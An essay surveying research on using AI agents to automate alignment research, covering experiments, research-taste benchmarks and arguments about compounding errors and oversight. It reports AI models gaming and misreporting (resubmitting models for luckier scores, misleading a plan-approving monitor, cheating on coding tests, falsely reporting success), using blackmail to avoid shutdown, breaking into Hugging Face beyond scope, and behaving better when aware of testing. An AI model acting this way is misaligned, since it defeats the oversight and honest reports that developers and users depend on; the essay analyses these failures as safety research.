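In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents the more practical task of training known faults out of models. The paper covers ten faults that researchers can already measure, including deception, hallucination and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). For each fault, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small open model. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, ran it for about half an hour on one processor, saw the score and tried again.

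The scoring made shortcuts difficult. Each fault had three to five benchmarks, and the agents' score was the geometric mean of the shares of the possible improvement they achieved on each. With three benchmarks, a method that achieves half of the possible improvement on each scores 0.5, while one that achieves 90% on two and nothing on the third scores 0. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. They also kept one benchmark per fault secret and used a monitoring model to check the agents' code for training on test questions or copying answers from a stronger model.

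For all ten faults, the agents' top method improved the model on the secret benchmark. The gains also held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. Almost every fault also showed gains in Petri, an automated audit in which one AI system puts another into difficult situations over several turns of conversation. This is better evidence of transfer than the April experiment provided. The variety of benchmarks seems to be part of the reason, since the results did not generalise when the agents worked towards a single benchmark.

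For comparison, 28 human researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to come up with an idea. They produced 30 ideas for seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct contest, because the people could not test and revise their ideas. They submitted about four per fault without seeing any scores. A full agent run scored roughly 150 methods in up to 48 hours, so at a steady pace the agents would have tried about 20 by the time they pulled ahead. Picking the highest of many noisy scores also overstates how good the winning method is. The highest of 150 draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean. If every method were equally good and chance alone gave the scores a standard deviation of two points, the winner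 would still score about five points above the average.

In another comparison, where both sides could iterate, Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from one of the human ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two sets did about equally well, so an experienced researcher's starting idea seems to add little for faults that already have good benchmarks. The people contributed earlier, by choosing the faults and checking that the benchmarks measured them.

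The monitors caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 cases the agent resubmitted the same model, hoping for a luckier score. In ten it built training data that copied a benchmark's format, and in eight it tried to mislead the monitor that approved its plans (some attempts fell into more than one group). Only one of the 39, a lucky resubmission, reached the top three for its fault. The count excludes any cheating the monitors missed, and Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

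### A weaker model trains a stronger one

In all of this work, a strong model improved much weaker ones. Using each generation of models to align the next would require a weaker model to improve a stronger one, and Chen and colleagues made an early attempt at this. They had Claude Sonnet 5 try to improve a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had received some early alignment training but had not been through most of Anthropic's usual process. Sonnet could write training examples but not invent new training methods, and it had to reduce all ten faults without making any significantly worse.

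Sonnet tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one raised the model's score on the Petri audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. That solution used about 2,400 examples, while one published method for aligning an open model used roughly 300,000.

This is the closest anyone has come to testing the plan described in the opening section, but the test was easy. On the Epoch index, Sonnet 5 scores 156 and the unfinished Opus scored 158. Epoch AI's confidence interval for Gemini 3 Pro runs from 151.5 to 158.4, so a two-point gap is hard to tell from none. Sonnet also tuned its examples to the same audit that produced the final score, and Anthropic's full training has to deal with far more than ten faults. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the improvement would survive heavy reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is how developers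 teach models to work as agents.

### Deciding what is worth studying

The agents in these experiments always had a score that showed which ideas worked, which researchers choosing between two proposals usually lack. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can make that choice for safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals, and experienced researchers rated them, discussed their disagreements and revised their ratings. Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 pairs on which the researchers felt strongly. They estimate that another human researcher would agree with the preferred choice 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

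With only 92 pairs, a score of 60% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so the best model may have been little better than guessing. It was clearly worse than the researchers.

These results are compatible with Chen and colleagues' finding that agents didn't need human ideas. Their agents could test 150 ideas and use benchmarks to pick the best, so poor judgement about any one idea did little harm. Anthropic similarly suggested, based on its April experiment, that running many inexpensive trials might make up for a lack of research taste. This works only where trials are inexpensive to run and the score is trustworthy.

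A weakness of TASTE is that its right answers are human preferences. Nobody carried out the 92 pairs of proposals to see which produced better research, so a model could lose points for picking the better proposal when the researchers picked the worse one. The researchers' agreement is some evidence that they were judging real differences in quality, but people trained in the same small field may also share its mistakes.

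### Is the next AI researcher more trustworthy?

For a loop in alignment research, the alignment work that one model does must also make the next model a more trustworthy researcher, so that people can safely rely on it for later work. None of these studies measured that step. METR measured how fast models become more capable. It tested Claude Opus 5.5 to estimate how much the model would speed up AI research, and states that it did not try to assess the model's alignment (METR, 2026). TasteVal and TASTE measure research skill, which a model could have while secretly pursuing its own aim.

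Chen and colleagues came closest, because they measured deception and reward hacking in the models that their agents had trained. They tested those models in benchmarks and staged conversations, but did not then use the retrained Opus as an alignment researcher. A model that no longer deceives users in an audit may still exaggerate the results of its own experiments.

Researchers could test this directly with Chen and colleagues' existing methods. They could give the same research tasks to a model before and after its automated alignment training and count how often each version cheats. If the first cheated in 2.4% of attempts and the second in 1.2%, about 1,600 attempts by each would probably reveal the difference. The count would include only cheating that monitors can detect, and the most serious failures in hard-to-check work may go undetected.

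## Does alignment research have the conditions that kept earlier loops going?

Nobody has yet shown that aligning one model makes it a more trustworthy researcher for aligning the next, but several plans depend on it. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, proposed the basic idea in 2022. He argued that people may never find a complete solution to alignment by themselves, and may not have to. They could build an AI system just capable and aligned enough to speed up alignment research, and use it to help align more capable ones. He called this system a minimal viable product, the business term for a first version that is good enough to use. According to AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview, OpenAI then set up a team to build a trustworthy AI researcher with human-level ability. The team gave itself four years to use this researcher to solve alignment for superintelligent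 systems, which would be far more capable than people.

*Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith, 2025) defines the target as AI that safely does all the thinking in alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. If people could align a superintelligence unaided, they could also build this easier system, and they would probably finish sooner with its help. If they couldn't align a superintelligence unaided, the AI researchers might still make it possible. People could keep supervising the work after reaching the target. Automation is attractive because it could supply so much labour. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* gives the example of 10,000 copies of the most competent and trustworthy researchers working at ten times human speed, which could do more research in months than the field has done so far.

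In the version that Bowkis and colleagues describe, each generation of AI helps produce the evidence that the next one isn't scheming, which means strategically pursuing a hidden aim. Each assessment must also estimate whether people will be able to judge the new model's research well enough to assess the model after it. Errors can therefore accumulate. If each assessment had an independent 5% chance of wrongly clearing a scheming model, the chance of at least one such mistake in ten generations would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A scheming model might sabotage the research that would expose it, whereas Maudslay could remeasure a finished screw and correct it.

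The tools in the historical cases improved fastest when people had an easy and valid way to measure improvement, noticed and survived their mistakes, and could check results independently. Most of the tools also benefited from other fields, and somebody had to work on the tool itself instead of only using it.

### Measuring alignment

A toolmaker could test flatness with three plates and some colouring matter. Carlsmith sorts research by how close it comes to having a test like this. In some work, researchers mainly check whether a number, such as a benchmark score, went up. In biology or physics, they must also decide whether an experiment was sound and what it means, but new data or mathematics can usually settle the argument. In philosophy and long-range forecasting, they can only think and argue, and their record of reaching agreement is much weaker. Carlsmith compares most alignment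 experiments to biology and physics. Some alignment work, such as defining agency, choosing an overall strategy or making the case that a system is safe, is closer to philosophy.

Leike, now at Anthropic, argues in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that researchers can already measure much of alignment. Weak-to-strong supervision has a numerical score, and automated audits like Petri show how readily a model misbehaves. In such audits, Anthropic's models improved considerably between May and November 2025, and OpenAI's and Google's improved too. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) finds that more capable models have been more aligned on several measures, but that the improvement has not been enough to match the higher stakes.

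These measures are cheap because alignment experiments run at computer speed and often need less computing power than capability experiments. Their validity is less certain, because a model may behave better when it detects that it is being tested. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) cites tests of Anthropic's Mythos Preview in which the model's output mentioned being tested in about 1% of transcripts, while probes of its internal workings detected awareness of testing in 29%. When researchers suppressed that awareness, misaligned behaviour increased modestly.

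Leike thinks models' awareness of being tested accounts for little of the measured progress. Anthropic removed a dataset that had made Opus 4.5 much more aware of tests, and the final model was less aware and less misaligned. The audits probably make models look somewhat better than they are but still reflect real differences between them. But all this evidence comes from models whose outputs people can read and understand.

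Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, objects that alignment isn't a fixed property that anyone could measure once and for all, because people want different things, their values change, and AI may help change them. This objection matters less for the plan described here, which depends on the narrower question of whether a model does its research honestly and has no hidden aim. Großmann accepts that developers can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions. But an AI doing open-ended research would not stay within such conditions for long.

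### Mistakes that people can learn from

Canners found spoiled cans, physicists saw false lines in their spectra, and chip designers got faulty chips back from the factory. Each mistake cost money, but people could correct it and try again. Bowkis and colleagues argue that science has usually progressed by correcting mistakes, despite much poor judgement by individual scientists. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 forced physicists to abandon the idea. Researchers correct mistakes less reliably in fields where hypotheses are harder to test, such as psychology.

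*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute, describes a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. Giving a new drug to a patient tests it directly but may kill the patient, while testing it in a dish is safe but may reveal little about its effects on patients. A developer who wants an AI system to make money can test it on a simulated trading account, then on a real one, and eventually by letting it try to raise a company's value. The risk grows at each step, but a failure need not be fatal and the developer learns from it.

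An equally direct test of alignment would be to deploy a superintelligence and see whether it caused a catastrophe. The safe alternatives are to study weaker models or ask human judges whether the research looks good, but either could give misleading results.

So far, developers have learned from mistakes. Leike recalls that Claude Sonnet 3.7 often cheated on coding tests, that OpenAI's o3 lied a lot, and that most models of that period would use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Some extra training data and exercises reduced this last kind of behaviour to almost nothing in Anthropic's tests from Sonnet 4.5 onward. In a more serious case in 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Großmann quotes one agent that acknowledged the attack was "outside intended scope" and then continued. People discovered the attack, and investigators could study it.

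So alignment research meets this condition at present, at least for failures that leave visible traces. Whether that lasts depends on how much researchers can learn about strong models from weak ones. If each generation is only slightly more capable than the last, lessons from one should mostly apply to the next. A large jump in capability could produce a kind of failure that nobody had seen in a harmless form.

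### Errors that reviewers miss

Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, argue that the plan could fail even if no AI system schemes. They start with what they call fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success. People do some of these well, such as judging whether a picture contains a bus. On others, human judgement is systematically wrong, so collecting more opinions doesn't remove the error. In alignment research, these include deciding what a test implies about a model's real aims, combining many results into one assessment, and choosing which lines of research deserve resources. Even routine work requires such judgements. For example, an agent that looks for bad behaviour in a model has to choose which behaviours to look for, how to set up a situation and how to interpret the response.

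If people train agents by approving or rejecting their research, the agents learn to avoid the errors that people notice. Suppose 80 papers each contain an obvious error and 20 each contain a subtle one, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors but only 10% of the subtle ones. Then 8 papers with obvious errors and 18 with subtle errors get through. Training on the reviewers' decisions repeats this selection many times, so the remaining errors are increasingly the kind that reviewers miss.

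AI agents may also make mistakes that no human colleague would. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveals to the target model that it is being tested. Later, agents may rely on arguments that people can't follow.

The amount of work adds to the problem. Lermen estimates that in a day, 10,000 agents could produce about a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), while 1,000 full-time human readers could read about 100 million words. People would have to rely on summaries written by other AI systems. People also tend to stop checking closely once a process has worked well a few times.

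Separate results can also mislead people who combine them, even if every individual result is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next model isn't scheming, but that all rely on one theory of how models behave. Suppose that scheming initially looks as likely as not, and that each paper halves the odds of it. If the papers were independent, the odds would fall to 1 in 2¹⁰, a probability of about 0.1%. Now suppose that there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, and that in that case the papers provide no evidence either way. The probability of scheming is then

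0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 0.05,

or about fifty times as high. Ten more papers based on the same theory would leave it at about 5%.

Bowkis and colleagues expect AI research to have more of these hidden connections than human research, because copies of a model share weights, training data and training methods. The connections can also change. If a new model learned to manipulate its own training, every result that relied on it being unable to do so would fail at the same time.

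People who know that AI research contains undetected errors could trust it less, losing speed but avoiding dangerous mistakes. However, discounting each paper separately doesn't correct for assumptions the papers share. If a cautious reader lets each paper divide the odds of scheming by 1.5 instead of 2, ten papers still bring the probability down to 1.7%, a third of the correct figure.

The argument shows how the plan could fail but doesn't establish how often it would. Existing models make the kinds of error it describes. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. But those errors were fairly easy to catch, and we don't know how many subtle ones reviewers miss in AI research compared with human research. Chen and colleagues used the argument to support starting with faults that existing benchmarks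 can measure, so that deciding whether a fix has worked doesn't depend on human opinion. People still have to judge whether the benchmarks measure the right thing.

### Can AI labour improve the checks?

Leike told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that evaluating work is easier than producing it for many tasks, including alignment research. If so, people could supervise researchers more productive than themselves. Evaluation is clearly easier in some mathematics, where a computer can check a formal proof that took years to find. The difference is smaller in chip design, where verification takes about half of a project's time.

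Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes how AI agents have made scientific ideas easy to produce, while testing them remains slow. The microbiologist José Penadés and his team had spent most of a decade working out how some superbugs spread antibiotic resistance. In two days, DeepMind's Co-Scientist produced five possible explanations and ranked the team's unpublished answer first. Scientists who don't already have the answer must still find out which of the system's suggestions are right. Even in mathematics, one DeepMind researcher expects "proof indigestion" as AI produces results faster than people can review them.

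Carlsmith suggests that developers first automate experimental work, which people can judge fairly well, and then use the automated work to find better ways of judging the rest of the research. In one kind of experiment, two AI systems debate a question with a known answer, and researchers record how often a judge who doesn't know the subject reaches the right conclusion. In another, physicists who don't work on string theory use AI to try to reproduce recent string theory results that the model has never seen. If a method of oversight works on such problems, people can use it to supervise more research, including research on oversight.

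This would be a real feedback loop, and its checks would only have to evaluate research at the level of top human experts, because the target is a system of that ability. This advantage can be easy to miss in the debate about superintelligence. But the experiments need known answers, which are scarcest in the philosophical work that people are worst at judging.

Bowkis and colleagues add that debate and similar methods break a hard question into easier ones, but some of these still require difficult judgements. The methods also lack a good way to combine uncertain answers that depend on one another. Researchers could also train agents on easier tasks and hope that the skill carries over to hard ones, but they couldn't confirm that it had without being able to judge the hard tasks.

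Progress so far has been uneven. *Alignment is not solved* reports little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, even though Leike's team focused its oversight research on them for much of 2025. Leike suggests working around the problem by letting models try many ideas, keeping the interesting results and asking models to replicate them many times. Replication would expose results that were due to luck, but not a mistaken assumption that every copy of the model shares.

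### Help from other fields

Microscopes and sequencers benefited from achromatic lenses, digital cameras and cheaper computers that came from other fields, and alignment research can expect similar help. Carlsmith points out that companies also need to judge AI work in biology, business and AI development, so they have commercial reasons to stop models from cheating on tests or telling people what they want to hear. Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing from forecasting and from safety engineering, where engineers use diagrams called Bayesian belief networks to record which pieces of evidence depend on others.

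This help could come too late, because a company might automate AI development before it automates biology, and build very capable models before anyone has learned to judge AI work in the other sciences. Errors in other fields are also usually less dangerous, so a check that is good enough for a business plan may not be good enough for deciding whether to deploy a model.

Another worry is that capability research, which aims to make models more capable, will gain more from automation than alignment research does. Lermen argues that this is likely, because capability results are easier to score. Progress in programming, for example, can be measured with SWE-bench Verified, where the best score rose from around 20% in 2024 to more than 85% by early 2026. Alignment is harder to test because a model can hide bad intentions, whereas it can't easily fake an ability it lacks. Even a vague question,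 such as whether a research idea is good, eventually gets an answer in capability research, because good ideas improve benchmark scores.

The difference in speed matters even if both kinds of research get faster. Suppose that building the next model and learning to align it would each take a year without AI, and that AI makes the first four times as fast and the second twice as fast. The model is ready after three months, but the alignment work takes six. The developer must either wait three more months or deploy a model that it doesn't yet know how to align, and it faces the same choice with every later generation.

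Alignment research has some advantages. If its experiments need less computing power, a chip shortage will slow it less than capability research. Developers also need some alignment to sell their products, since a programming assistant that cheats on tests does its job badly. But these advantages are weakest for the failures that the plan most needs to prevent, because a scheming model might behave well for customers.

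### Work on the tool itself

Someone had to pay for electron microscopes' aberration correctors, and sequencers improved partly because genome centres employed engineers to work on them. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, doubts that most people who want to build AI tools for alignment know what those tools should do. He compares them to founders of a laboratory equipment company who have never worked in a laboratory, and guesses that their inexperience makes success about ten times less likely. He advises them to work on alignment first, then build a tool for a few particular researchers, who can quickly report its faults.

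Wentworth also uses the thermometer to explain why automating a task may not be useful. A machine that imitated a person touching an object and describing how hot it felt would have been little use. Thermometers were valuable because people had discovered that a single number predicts which of two objects will warm the other. By analogy, an AI system that quickly runs today's alignment tests may achieve little if researchers haven't yet found the right thing to measure.

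For Wentworth, coding an experiment takes hours or days, while working out which experiment would be useful takes weeks or months. If the coding takes two days and the thinking takes thirty, instant coding would save only 6% of the time. Leike, by contrast, reports that decisions based on research taste take up only a small fraction of his team's time. Both may be right, because they do different kinds of research. Wentworth was also writing before AI agents could run long experiments by themselves. Which kind of research is more important is one of the main disagreements behind the plan to automate alignment research.

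In an informal poll around the release of Opus 4.5 in November 2025, Leike's colleagues who manage alignment work at Anthropic said they would give up 10% to 25% of their staff to keep their AI assistants and coding tools. That trade would break even only if the tools raised the remaining staff's output by at least 11% to 33%. Such a gain was substantial but far from automated research, and models have become much more capable since.

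Michael Dickens questions whether companies would use their AI labour on alignment at all. They already employ many capable human researchers and assign only a small minority of them to alignment. Dickens sees little reason to expect a different split once the researchers are AI systems, especially if a competitor is only months behind. Companies might answer that they will change their priorities once models are more dangerous, but Dickens thinks they should demonstrate this by changing them now.

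A small share of research labour could still be enough for alignment. If a company spends 5% of its research labour on alignment and AI multiplies all its labour by ten, alignment research gets ten times as much. But capability research also grows tenfold and remains 19 times as large. Whether alignment research keeps up then depends on how quickly alignment gets harder as models improve. Outsiders can't easily check how companies divide their resources, since Anthropic dropped that question from METR's investigation.

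### Practices worth borrowing

Alignment researchers could plant errors to find out what their checks miss, as LIGO did with false signals. They have begun to do this with models. Carlsmith cites a 2025 study by Samuel Marks and colleagues that tested whether different auditing methods could uncover hidden objectives. Bowkis and colleagues propose doing the same with research papers. One team would have an AI agent hide errors in the papers, and another would try to find them with AI help. This would measure how often reviewers catch errors, at least ones like those planted.

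More evidence supports held-out tests. In February 2026, mathematicians set ten unpublished research problems for a contest called First Proof, so that no model could have seen the answers in training. According to Google DeepMind, its Aletheia system solved six within the week allowed, the best result. In alignment research, the best methods from Chen and colleagues' agents also performed well on secret benchmarks. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing agents on finished research projects whose results appeared after the model's training cutoff. Such tests can show that an agent reaches known answers honestly, but the answers to questions about models more capable than today's are not yet known.

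The evidence for independently trained reviewers is more mixed. The research on subliminal learning is a reason to use a reviewer from a different model family, but models from different families may still share faults, because companies train them on much of the same text. Human outsiders can also help. Großmann cites recent audits that found gaps in the systems companies use to monitor their models. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) recommends that several teams try to break every important safety result, and that outside auditors earn at least as much credit as the people who made the discovery. That credit would give reviewers a reason to look for errors that others had missed.

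Pauses between generations would allow more time for all these checks. But the history of instruments suggests that time alone achieves little. Scherzer's idea for correcting electron lenses could not be put into practice for fifty years, until microscopes were steadier and computers were better. Even so, Carlsmith considers restraint in capability research extremely important, because hurried alignment work during very rapid progress would be dangerous even with AI help. The closest evidence from AI comes from work on a single model, Claude Opus 4. Early versions deceived people at record rates in tests, and Anthropic fixed most of the problem before releasing the model. The delay was useful because the developers already knew from the tests what to fix.
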